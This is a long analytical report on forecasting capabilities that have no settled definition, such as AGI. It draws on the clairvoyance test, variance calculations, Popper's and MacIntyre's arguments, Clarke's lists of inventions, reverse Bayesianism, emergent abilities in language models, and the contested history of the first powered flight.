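# Forecasting the arrival of capabilities that have no settled definition

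## What it means to forecast a capability without a definition

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines will be able to do, and when. Some forecasts concern quantities that people already measure, such as the price of computer memory or the range of an electric car. Others concern capabilities, such as flying, translating a text, holding a conversation or thinking. People have often predicted when machines would gain a capability before agreeing on what would count as having it. They do so today with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with abilities as broad as a human's, whose exact definition is disputed.

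Two complaints about such forecasts are easy to confuse. The first is that the forecasts had to be inaccurate because the forecasters did not know what they were forecasting. The second is that the forecasters knew well enough, but the missing definition made it hard to judge later whether they had been right. If the first complaint is correct, sharper wording should produce more accurate dates, but if the second is correct, it will only make the forecasts easier to score.

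### Written criteria, loose names and missing concepts

In this report, a milestone is an achievement whose arrival date someone forecasts. Some milestones come with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when the event has happened. A program's victory over the reigning world chess champion in a match under tournament rules is close to this kind, because two people applying the rules independently would name the same day.

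A loosely defined milestone has a name but no agreed boundary. Informed people usually agree about the clear cases, such as that a pocket calculator is not an artificial general intelligence (AGI), but disagree about the cases in between. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in current use. One requires a system to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another requires it to match a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and a third requires AI to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

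An unconceived capability is one that nobody has a concept of when the forecast is made. A forecaster in 1800 could not have predicted when the first computer virus would appear, because nobody had even a vague idea of such a thing. Arguments that nobody can foresee an idea before having it may well be sound for capabilities like this, but they do not carry over without further argument to AGI, which people have named, argued about and tried to build.

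Most long-range technology forecasts start from some concept of the technology but lack full written criteria for it. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed forecasts of ten or more years for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), points out that they often concern technologies and measures that were not well defined at the time.

### Four ways a missing definition could do harm

People who forecast the same named capability may be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that an AGI forecast could refer to: the first existence of a capable system, probably inside the company that built it; its integration into widely used products; and the onset of measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be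 right. The stages can be far apart. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, although software spreads faster than wiring and the RAND team cautions against assuming the same lag for AI. Anyone who averages the two dates, or uses the computer scientist's forecast to plan for the economist's event, will get a wrong date even if both forecasts are right. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree widely even when they share a definition.

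A loose forecast may also be impossible to score. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments*, a paper on contests in which forecasters compete on the same questions, that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on context, so hardly any outcome refutes it. A vaguely defined event causes a similar problem. Someone can give AGI by 2035 a probability of exactly 70 per cent, and still nobody may be able to say afterwards whether it arrived. Some loose forecasts can still be scored because, as Open Philanthropy notes in its review, all the reasonable readings sometimes come out the same way. When they do not, the forecast may still have been good, but nobody can tell. This harms accuracy slowly and indirectly, because forecasters who never learn that they missed have little reason to change their methods.

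Tetlock and colleagues describe two defences used by forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. A loose definition allows a third, that the event did happen if the words are read in the right sense. If a generous judge accepts this, the record looks better than the forecasting was. A hostile judge can use the same looseness to make a sound forecast look foolish, so the distortion can go either way, though forecasters generally care more about their own record than anyone else does.

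Forecasters can write precise criteria for a loosely defined capability, but the precise question may miss what people wanted to know. A criterion is valid to the extent that meeting it means the capability people cared about has arrived. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers care about the stability of the eurozone, while a tournament can ask about Spanish bond yields, which are easy to check but reveal little about the eurozone on their own. Critics compare this to a drunkard looking for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Sarma and colleagues suspect that precise criteria make AI forecasts earlier, because forecasting platforms must adopt targets narrower than most conceptions of AGI, and narrower targets are easier to reach. That holds when a criterion omits part of what the broad notion requires,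 but a criterion that adds an incidental requirement, such as a robotics task, could just as well make the forecast later.

Only confusion about what is being forecast directly affects accuracy. Forecasts that cannot be scored, or that are scored too generously, make the record less reliable for judging accuracy. A forecast of a poor substitute can be perfectly accurate and still not tell people what they wanted to know.

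### The clairvoyance test

The usual check on whether a question has a definite meaning is the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew every future fact could answer it without first asking what it means.

The test comes from a group at Stanford Research Institute (later SRI International) that worked in decision analysis, which applies formal methods to choices under uncertainty. Analysts there interviewed experts to turn their judgment into probability distributions. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes the procedure. Such an interview fails if the analyst and the expert have different quantities in mind, so *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) tells the analyst to ask whether a clairvoyant could give the value as a single number without requesting clarification.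 "The price of wheat in 1980" fails this test because the clairvoyant would need to know how much wheat, what kind, on which date, at which exchange, and whether to quote the buying or the selling price. The manual replaces it with the closing price of 10,000 bushels on June 30, 1980, at the Chicago Commodity Exchange.

The repaired question still omits the kind of wheat, which is on the manual's list, but the exchange's rules would presumably settle that. Precise questions get much of their precision from institutions like the exchange that have already defined the terms, and a new capability seldom has such an institution.

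Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, called his check for whether a question is well defined the clarity test. He wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that it "makes sure we know what we are talking about". Howard imagined putting the question to a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and instrument but, in his later teaching, has no judgment. That restriction makes the test hard for capabilities to pass. If asked whether AGI will exist by 2035, the clairvoyant could recite every test score, layoff and press release from that year, but would still have to ask what the questioner meant by AGI.

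A question can pass the clairvoyant test and still be a poor one. "Will OpenAI announce before 2030 that it has built AGI?" nearly passes, but it is about an announcement rather than a capability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that such an announcement would have no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers or safety. A question can also pass without any definition if its author appoints a judge. Open Philanthropy's review cites a forecast about "low-energy nuclear reaction" devices that did not define "convincing evidence" but named two people to decide, with three physicists to break a tie. The clairvoyant would only have to report the verdict, but a forecaster has to predict how the judges will decide as well as what happens with the devices.

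### Timing error and the range of qualifying dates

Two numbers make it possible to compare cases as different as flight and translation. The first is timing error, the year the event happened minus the year forecast, so a positive number means the event came later than forecast. A forecast of a loosely defined milestone has a separate timing error for each reading of the milestone, whereas a forecast with written criteria has only one. The second number therefore measures the range of qualifying dates, which is the number of years between the earliest and latest dates on which a machine met the milestone, under the readings that people have defended.

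Suppose someone forecast that a machine would reach a milestone in 2030, and one reached it in 2034 under the most lenient definition and in 2046 under the strictest. The forecast was then 4 to 16 years too early. The choice of definition can change the error by up to 12 years, but the forecast was at least 4 years too early under any definition. If the forecast had been 2040, it would have been between 6 years too late and 6 years too early, and the definition could explain the whole error.

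"Could explain" is a weaker claim than "did explain", and the lenient date does not help a forecaster who clearly meant the strict reading. The range also depends on who has argued about the milestone. One persistent advocate can widen it, and a milestone that nobody cares about tends to have a short range. With those reservations, the histories of powered flight, computer chess, machine translation and conversational tests each provide both numbers.

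For AGI, we don't yet know the latest date in the range. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, observed in 2026 that serious people had declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still placed it a decade or more away. If the later forecasts prove right by the forecasters' own definitions, the range will span at least about eleven years. Toner attributes this spread to AI's uneven progress. If machines had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, they might have met all the rival definitions at about the same time. A bad definition does no harm when a capability arrives suddenly. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether it should be obvious when someone has built AGI, if AGI is so momentous. They think AGI marks no discontinuity in what AI systems can do or in their effects, and if so, we should expect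 a long range of qualifying dates.

### How much a doubtful definition adds to a forecast

Doubt about the definition also widens the uncertainty of a forecast for an event still to come, and the amount is easy to calculate. Take an invented milestone with two readings, and a forecaster who thinks it equally likely that people will settle on either. The mean date is 2030 on the lenient reading and 2040 on the strict one. In both cases the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the mean, is 6 years. The variance is the square of that, and the law of total variance gives the variance of the whole forecast:

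Var(T) = E[Var(T | R)] + Var(E[T | R])

Here T is the arrival date, R is the reading, and E stands for an average. The first term is the average variance within a reading, 6² = 36. The second is the variance of the two means, 5² = 25, because they lie 5 years either side of 2035. The total variance is 61, which gives a standard deviation of about 7.8 years.

Not knowing which reading will prevail therefore adds 1.8 years of spread. Settling the definition would still leave 6 years of uncertainty. If the distribution for each reading is bell-shaped, the combined forecast has a single peak, so nobody could tell from its shape that it mixes answers to two questions.

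When the readings are 40 years apart, at 2030 and 2070, each mean lies 20 years from the midpoint, which contributes 400 to the variance. The total variance is 436, which gives a standard deviation of about 20.9 years, and nearly all of the spread is due to the definition. The average date, 2050, is useless as a prediction because the chance that the event falls within five years of it is about 0.6 per cent, assuming the distribution under each reading is bell-shaped.

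| Years between the two readings | Standard deviation within each reading | Total variance | Total standard deviation | Share of variance due to the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 years | 61 | 7.8 years | 41% |
| 40 | 6 years | 436 | 20.9 years | 92% |
| 10 | 20 years | 425 | 20.6 years | 6% |

The milestone in the bottom row is so remote that the forecaster is unsure by decades on either reading, and a ten-year difference between the readings hardly matters. Toner likewise observes that AGI was always a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept, and that the fuzziness did little harm until AI systems came close enough to be inside it. When two readings are equally likely, the definition contributes more than half the variance once the gap between their mean dates exceeds twice the standard deviation within each. If that standard deviation is 6 years, the gap must exceed 12. The definition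 contributes less when one reading is much more likely than the other. If nine people in ten would accept the lenient reading, a ten-year gap adds 9 to the variance, compared with 25 at even odds.

All this assumes that the forecaster knows about both readings and allows for them. A forecaster who considers only the lenient reading will name 2030, report a spread of 6 years, and be overconfident. If people are then equally likely to settle on either reading, that forecaster's typical miss (the square root of the average squared timing error) is about 9.3 years, compared with 7.8 for the forecaster who named 2035.

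### Why famous cases mislead

History can show how far apart the readings of real milestones lie, but the well-known cases are a biased sample. Open Philanthropy's review found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdote. Writers list old forecasts that now look prescient or ones that failed, depending on whether they think such forecasting is feasible. Flight, chess, translation and machine conversation are famous partly because some forecasts about them were conspicuously wrong, or because people argued for years over what counted. Few stories are told about milestones that arrived roughly on time and without dispute. The famous cases can therefore show how a missing definition did harm and how large the harm could get, but estimating how often it happens requires forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out.

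## Arguments that new capabilities cannot be predicted, and the replies

The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre both argued that some developments are logically impossible to predict, however good the record of past forecasts. If their arguments applied to loosely defined milestones as well as to capabilities no one has conceived of yet, forecasting AGI would be hopeless no matter how precisely AGI was defined.

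### Popper's argument

Popper's target was "historicism", his word for theories that claim to find laws or patterns in history and to predict its course from them. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism was a leading example. The preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) contains a refutation in five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out:

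1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicists are trying to build such a theory, so their project fails.

McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and managing land.

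The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper's informal reason for it was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery. Popper found his informal reason convincing but did not regard it as a proof. In 1982 he published a formal argument meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he inferred from this that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

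Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, nobody knows it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions.

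The definition also allows most of what technology forecasters do. An astronomer can predict that people will know within ten years whether a particular lunar crater contains ice, without knowing whether it does. Similarly, someone who gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 40 per cent is estimating the chance that people will find out how to build it by then, and doesn't have to state any of the discoveries involved. Popper's formal argument concerns the results themselves, so it doesn't rule out such forecasts either.

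Popper accepted that his argument did not rule out all prediction. Economists, for example, could still predict what would happen under stated conditions, and the argument excluded historical predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects the events predicted. These exceptions do little to help technology forecasters, because few things depend more on the growth of knowledge than the arrival of a new capability.

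Popper's separate objection to extrapolating trends applies more directly to forecasters' methods. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and Popper thought human society was neither. A trend, unlike a scientific law, can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Many AI forecasts extend a trend in computing power or test scores, so the objection applies to them whether or not the target capability has been defined. But the possibility that a trend will break is a reason to forecast a wide range of dates, and Popper granted that observing trends can be useful in practice.

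### MacIntyre and the wheel

MacIntyre gave a version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981), with an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that the prediction is self-defeating, because describing the wheel amounts to inventing it. MacIntyre concluded that predicting a radically new concept is "itself conceptually incoherent". The Acton Institute's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes those words against technology forecasts by Bill Gates.

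The word "radically" greatly narrows MacIntyre's argument. He considered the objection that Jules Verne and the myth of Icarus had anticipated human flight, and replied that a flying machine is not a radically new concept. Anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two ideas. By the same standard, AGI isn't radically new, since it combines the idea of a machine with the idea of human abilities. The Acton Institute concedes that much of what Gates predicted was not radically new either.

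The example also equates describing a thing with making it. A Stone Age forecaster who had just described the wheel could still have been wrong about when someone would build a working cart. In 1945 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described the communications satellite in some technical detail, but he expected it to arrive much later than it did. He did not try to patent it, and later wrote that he would at least have tried had he imagined that experimental models would be working while he was still in his forties.

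MacIntyre also argued from mathematics. He said that a program that predicts which unproved statements will be proved within ten years would need a procedure for picking out provable statements, and the logician Alonzo Church had shown that no general procedure of that kind exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. But MacIntyre's program has to identify only some of the provable statements. Church's theorem rules out a method that settles every case, but it allows one that is right about some cases and gives no answer for the rest. It also has no bearing on probabilistic forecasts, such as a mathematician's estimate that a conjecture has a 70 per cent chance of being proved by 2040.

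MacIntyre accepted that discovery is predictable in some ways, and that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. But if researchers disagree about what they are trying to build, adding more of them may bring several different things closer, and a forecaster will learn less from counting researchers about when any one of those things will arrive. A missing definition could therefore make forecasts less accurate, although MacIntyre offered no data on the size of the effect.

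### Forecasting a function without the mechanism

The Stone Age forecaster could have avoided the problem by predicting that within ten years someone would find a less tiring way to move heavy loads. This describes what a device does for people but leaves out how it works. People could ask for a machine to carry a person through the air without knowing anything about wings or engines. Mises Wire mentions a similar reply to Popper, that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set. The article sets this reply aside in favour of the point about definitions, but the reply is more useful for technology forecasting. It allows for the possibility that the details of a discovery are unforeseeable, because the forecaster doesn't need them.

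A forecaster who knows what a machine should do, but has no idea how it might do it, cannot tell whether the obstacles will take ten years to overcome or three hundred. MacIntyre distinguished rationally grounded prediction from mere foretelling, and put Verne's aeroplanes and submarines in the second group.

A function also tends to have a vague boundary. Balloons and gliders both carry people through the air, but whether either counts as flying depends on details that the function alone doesn't specify. Forecasters who know the mechanism can write it into the definition, as people did when they specified a powered machine heavier than air. Many milestones are loosely defined because people name the function they want long before they know which machines will come close to providing it.

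The arguments of Popper and MacIntyre are therefore relevant to the timing of milestones that depend on an idea nobody has had yet. They don't show that a milestone is unpredictable because it is loosely defined. Whether AGI depends on such an idea is a dispute about AI research, and agreeing on a definition of AGI would not settle it unless the definition specified how the system must work.

### Clarke's lists of expected and unexpected inventions

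Clarke tried to sort inventions into "unexpected" and "expected" lists in *Profiles of the Future*, which he wrote in the early 1960s and revised several times. Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reproduces the lists from the 1999 edition, where each has sixteen entries. The unexpected list includes X-rays, nuclear energy, photography, sound recording, transistors and the discovery of what the stars are made of. As far as Clarke knew, nobody had foreseen any of its entries much before they happened. The expected list consists of ideas that people have had for hundreds or thousands of years, such as automobiles, flying machines, submarines, telephones, immortality and telepathy.

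"Expected" on Clarke's list means only that people had already had the idea. The list includes communication with the dead as well as the steam engine, so having a name for a capability is not evidence that it will arrive. Clarke called the list deliberately provocative and wrote that his book was about what could be done, not when.

People had already conceived of several capabilities on the "unexpected" list. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never know the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. He needed a clear idea of such knowledge to deny that it was possible, but he had no idea of the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the light they emit or absorb. Ernest Rutherford, a leading figure in discovering the structure of the atom, mocked people who predicted that we would one day harness its energy. Those people had evidently named the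 capability. The first nuclear chain reaction took place five years after Rutherford's death and used uranium fission, which nobody had discovered when he mocked them. Television is also on the list, although Mises Wire mentions early forecasts of it.

In these cases people had conceived of the function but did not know the mechanism. Clarke called Comte's and Rutherford's mistake a "failure of imagination", in which the forecaster does not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. He contrasted it with a "failure of nerve", in which the forecaster will not accept what the available facts imply. He thought this had happened with early denials that people could fly. A better definition would not have corrected either mistake.

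Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, writes that he knows of no data behind Clarke's lists of expected and unexpected inventions. He thinks Clarke simply asked whether a brilliant inventor of the past, such as Leonardo da Vinci, would have found the device baffling. Clarke discusses that question in the same chapter, but it differs from whether anybody foresaw the device. For example, Clarke lists telephones as expected, though their workings would have puzzled Leonardo, because the wish to talk to someone far away would have been familiar to him.

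Kelly suggests that people expect an invention when it resembles something they can already picture. They could picture the automobile as a carriage without a horse, and the World Wide Web as the universal library they had long wanted. This helps explain why so many named milestones have vague boundaries. The analogy gives people a name and some clear cases, and they don't have to decide how close the resemblance must be until a machine comes close to qualifying.

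Clarke's lists make it hard to deny that some important capabilities arrive without warning. He wrote of X-rays, for example, that even the most daring prophet had never suggested looking inside the living body. But the lists cannot show how often this happens, because Clarke chose the entries himself and the "unexpected" list could include only capabilities that had already arrived.

Clarke did once give dates, in a novel he wrote in 1947. He put the first impact on the Moon in 1959, manned satellites in 1970 and the Moon landing in 1978. The first date was exactly right, and the third was nine years too late, a timing error of −9. The second error depends on what counts as a manned satellite. It is also −9 if Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 qualifies, but +1 if the phrase means a space station, because the first crew boarded one in 1971. These dates are weak evidence about forecasting, because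 there are only three, they come from a novel, and Clarke recalled them after two of the events had turned out well for him. But he had the basic physics of rockets to work from, and only one of the three errors depends on a definition.

### Probabilities for possibilities that nobody has listed

Economists and philosophers who study "unawareness" ask how people should reason when their list of possibilities is incomplete. Standard probability theory does not directly answer this question. People can use Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities of possibilities they have already considered, but not to assign a probability to one they have never thought of.

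The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for the moment when a new possibility comes to mind, which they called reverse Bayesianism. The new possibility takes some probability away from the old ones, and the old ones keep their proportions to one another. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule as

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

where E and F are any two events that the person had already considered, π₀ is the person's probability before the discovery and π₁ the probability after it.

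A hypothetical forecaster in 1938 has never heard of atomic energy and wants to predict which source will generate most of a country's electricity in 1990. The forecaster gives coal a probability of 0.60, hydroelectric dams 0.30 and oil 0.10. In 1939 the forecaster reads about fission and gives it a probability of 0.20. The other three must now share 0.80, and under reverse Bayesianism each keeps four fifths of its earlier probability. Coal falls to 0.48, dams to 0.24 and oil to 0.08, so coal is still twice as likely as dams.

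| Source | Before fission | After, with proportions kept | After, if fission mostly displaces coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Dams | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Oil | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fission | not considered | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A forecaster most needs the figure for fission, but the rule provides no basis for choosing 0.20. Any other figure would satisfy the rule equally well.

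It is also not obvious that the proportions should stay the same. Suppose the forecaster thinks that a country with enough rivers will build dams whatever else is available, and that only a country with few rivers will rely on coal. Fission would then compete mainly with coal. The last column of the table shows one set of probabilities that fits this belief, in which coal is only about one and a half times as likely as dams. The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson have raised objections of this kind. They argue that a new possibility can affect the old ones unequally, so rationality does not always require reverse Bayesianism. *Unforeseen Evidence* accepts that becoming aware of something can itself be informative. It separates the growth of awareness, which preserves the proportions, from an ordinary update on whatever else the person has learned. This preserves the rule for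 the first step but makes it hard to test, because anyone whose proportions change can attribute the change to the second step.

A cautious forecaster would have reserved some probability for surprises from the start. Steele and Stefánsson discuss people who suspect that their list is incomplete and add a catch-all, meaning "something I have not thought of". The forecaster of 1938 might have given coal 0.54, dams 0.27, oil 0.09 and the catch-all 0.10. On learning of fission, the forecaster could move 0.06 from the catch-all to fission and leave the other entries unchanged. But if 0.20 seems right for fission, the catch-all was too small, and the forecaster also has to lower the probabilities of the named sources.

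A catch-all can pass the clairvoyance test if the named entries are precise, because the clairvoyant only has to check whether the winner is among them. But the forecaster cannot describe the surprise, which makes a catch-all awkward to use in forecasting dates. An undiscovered method would bring a milestone forward and an undiscovered obstacle would delay it, so a forecaster with no reason to think one more likely than the other can only widen the range of dates in both directions.

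Past surprises might indicate how large the catch-all should be. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models a person who draws objects one at a time, some of a kind never seen before, and tracks only which draws match earlier ones. Under a simple rule, this person gives a new kind a probability of 1/(n + 1) after n draws and divides the rest according to how often each known kind has appeared. After six draws of kind A and three of kind B, the probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for something new. If the tenth draw is a new kind, C, they become 6/11 for A, 3/11 for B, 1/11 for C and 1/11 for another new kind. The rule keeps A twice as likely as B, as reverse Bayesianism requires, and also gives a probability for the unknown.

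This works if the draws come from a stable process in which their order does not matter. But inventions depend on earlier inventions, so their order matters a great deal, and Popper's complaint that history does not repeat itself fully applies. Someone would also have to decide which past inventions were new in kind, and Clarke's lists show how much people could disagree about that.

### Abilities that nobody had tested for

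Large language models, which learn to predict text from huge collections of writing, have surprised their own developers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, described how a model's average error in predicting text fell smoothly as developers used more computing power and data, but particular abilities could appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, almost never added three-digit numbers correctly. The version with 13 billion was right about 8 per cent of the time, and the one with 175 billion about 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that an ability may go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it, because people can type anything into such a model.

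Everyone already had the concept of addition, so these were not unconceived capabilities. Part of the surprise came from the scoring, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a model scores a point only if it gets all five digits of an answer right, and its chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others. As that chance rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the score jumps from about 3 per cent to 59 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many sudden jumps became smooth curves when they gave partial credit. But Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, even with a smoother measure, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the model's average error fell below a threshold.

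Partial credit can help a forecaster who already has a test and a series of results from smaller models. It can't help with an ability that nobody has tried to measure, because there are no earlier results to extrapolate from. Such an ability is recorded as arriving when someone first thinks to ask a model for it, which may be long after the first model had it.

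## Powered flight and the dispute over who flew first

People wanted to fly for thousands of years before a machine carried any of them, but what counted as flight was only loosely defined. In the years before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, some well-informed people expected flying machines soon, others expected them in about fifty years, and others never expected them. After 1903, people argued for decades about who had flown first. The forecasters had different achievements in mind, which might account for some of their errors.

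### What the forecasters meant by flight

In December 1896 Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer trying to revive Britain's Aeronautical Society, invited the physicist Lord Kelvin to join. Kelvin refused, writing that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected no good results from any of the trials he had heard of (Pritchard, 1956, *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow*). He gave no date, so his forecast has no timing error to calculate. "Navigation" also suggests travelling somewhere, which is more than leaving the ground. Lists of failed predictions often attribute a blunter statement to him. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, for example, has him declaring in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. The letter is better evidence of what he thought, because it survives in his own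 hand.

Samuel Langley, the astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, was just as confident that flight would come soon. After his unpiloted steam-driven model flew in May 1896, he wrote in *McClure's Magazine* that he had shown mechanical flight to be practicable, and that "the great universal highway overhead is now soon to be opened" (the article appears in Library of America's *Into the Blue*, 2013). If the highway means commercial air travel, "soon" was optimistic, since the first scheduled airline using aeroplanes began service in 1914.

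The astronomer Simon Newcomb made two claims that people often treat as one. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he argued that a machine able to carry even one man "from place to place at pleasure" would require some new metal or some new force. In a second essay, published in October 1903 and reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he considered it virtually proved that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could make a "practicable machine by which men shall fly long distances through the air".

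The Wrights' first flight, which lasted 12 seconds and covered 37 metres, refuted neither claim. The 1901 claim arguably failed in October 1905, when Wilbur Wright circled a pasture near Dayton, Ohio, for 39 kilometres. The other claim failed either when Wilbur flew 124 kilometres on the last day of 1908 or when Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages in 1911, depending on what counts as a long distance. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* set Newcomb's words beside Atwood's achievement. Newcomb was wrong about the new metal and the new force on any reading, because these aeroplanes consisted mostly of wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine.

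George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, wrote in 1901 that confident prophecies of success in the air were "wholly unwarranted, if not absurd". He gave no date of his own.

In *Anticipations* (1901), H. G. Wells predicted that "very probably before 1950" a successful aeroplane would have "soared and come home safe and sound". The Wrights had done this by 1905. But in a footnote elsewhere in the book, Wells wrote that he thought it improbable that flying would ever seriously change transport and communication. By the late 1950s, more people were crossing the Atlantic by air than by sea. A forecast of "flight" alone would not have separated his correct prediction about the machine from his mistaken one about its effects.

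Wilbur Wright's forecast is known only from his own recollection. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, included in Great Aviation Quotes, he confessed that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He was speaking at an award ceremony, where a good story would have been welcome, and other accounts of the conversation have him saying "not in our lifetime" or "not in a thousand years". His doubt seems to have been more about when people would fly than whether they could. In a letter of May 1900, collected in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man".

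These writers all meant a machine heavier than air, though their definitions were loose about how far and how well it had to fly. Balloons had carried people since 1783, so if they counted, the milestone was already more than a century old. Kelvin excluded them explicitly, Newcomb separated the "flying-machine properly so-called" from the airship, and Wells discussed balloons and aeroplanes as different machines.

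### One to ten million years

On 7 October 1903 Langley's full-size machine fell into the Potomac River with his assistant, Charles Manly, aboard. Two days later the New York Times published an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, with a now notorious forecast. Its anonymous writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. From this the writer concluded that mathematicians and mechanics, working continuously, might produce a real flying machine in one to ten million years.

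The writer gave no reason for multiplying the bird's time by a thousand, and argued only that a bird tries to fly, whereas a machine passively obeys natural laws. The writer also joked that Manly wore his cork jacket to keep warm at high altitude, but conceded that Langley's design probably ought to fly and blamed its failure on the difficulty of building anything exactly as calculated.

Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* treats the figure as something the newspaper actually proposed, and Business Jet Traveler includes it in its list of bad predictions. The figure was more likely mockery. The writer did seriously think that people could spend their effort more profitably on something else, and that opinion looked poor ten weeks later. But scoring the joke as a forecast would give a timing error of minus one million years, which would swamp the other forecasts'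 errors in any average.

### The rival claims

Historians now usually require a first aeroplane flight to be powered, piloted, sustained and controlled, and they want reliable witnesses. The leading claims meet different combinations of these criteria.

| Claim | Distance | Powered | Piloted | Sustained | Controlled | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clément Ader, October 1890 | About 50 m, by his account | Yes | Yes | No | No | His own helpers |
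| Hiram Maxim, July 1894 | Rose from its rails, no free flight | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Langley's model, May 1896 | About 1,000 m | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gustave Whitehead, August 1901 | About 800 m, by a newspaper's account | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Contradictory |
| Wrights, December 1903 | 37 m, later 260 m | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Five local people |
| Wrights, October 1905 | 39 km | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Local people |
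| Alberto Santos-Dumont, November 1906 | 220 m | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely | Official |
| Henri Farman, January 1908 | Over 1 km, in a circle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without roll control | Official |

Ader's bat-winged steam machine had no means of steering. Maxim's huge steam biplane ran along a track with guard rails to hold it down, and it lifted hard enough to break one of them. Both machines got off the ground, but a machine can do that and then coast on the speed it has already gained. Even a pilotless model had to do more than that to count as flying. *Samuel Pierpoint Langley*, a historical account, describes one of Langley's earlier trials, in which the model stayed up for about three seconds, climbing to an angle of sixty degrees before sliding backwards into the water.

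A Bridgeport newspaper reported that Whitehead, a German immigrant in Connecticut, flew more than two years before the Wrights. No known photograph shows his machine in the air, and professional aviation historians reject the claim. Connecticut's legislature nevertheless passed a bill in 2013 that credits him with the first flight.

Brazilians learn at school that Santos-Dumont invented the aeroplane. His supporters stress that his machine took off on its own wheels, in front of official observers. The Wrights took off from a rail, and from 1904 they usually added a falling weight to pull the machine forward. In December 1903 they had no weight, but they had a strong headwind, which makes the distance of their best flight ambiguous. The machine covered 260 metres of ground in 59 seconds, but American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* puts the distance through the air at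 over half a mile.

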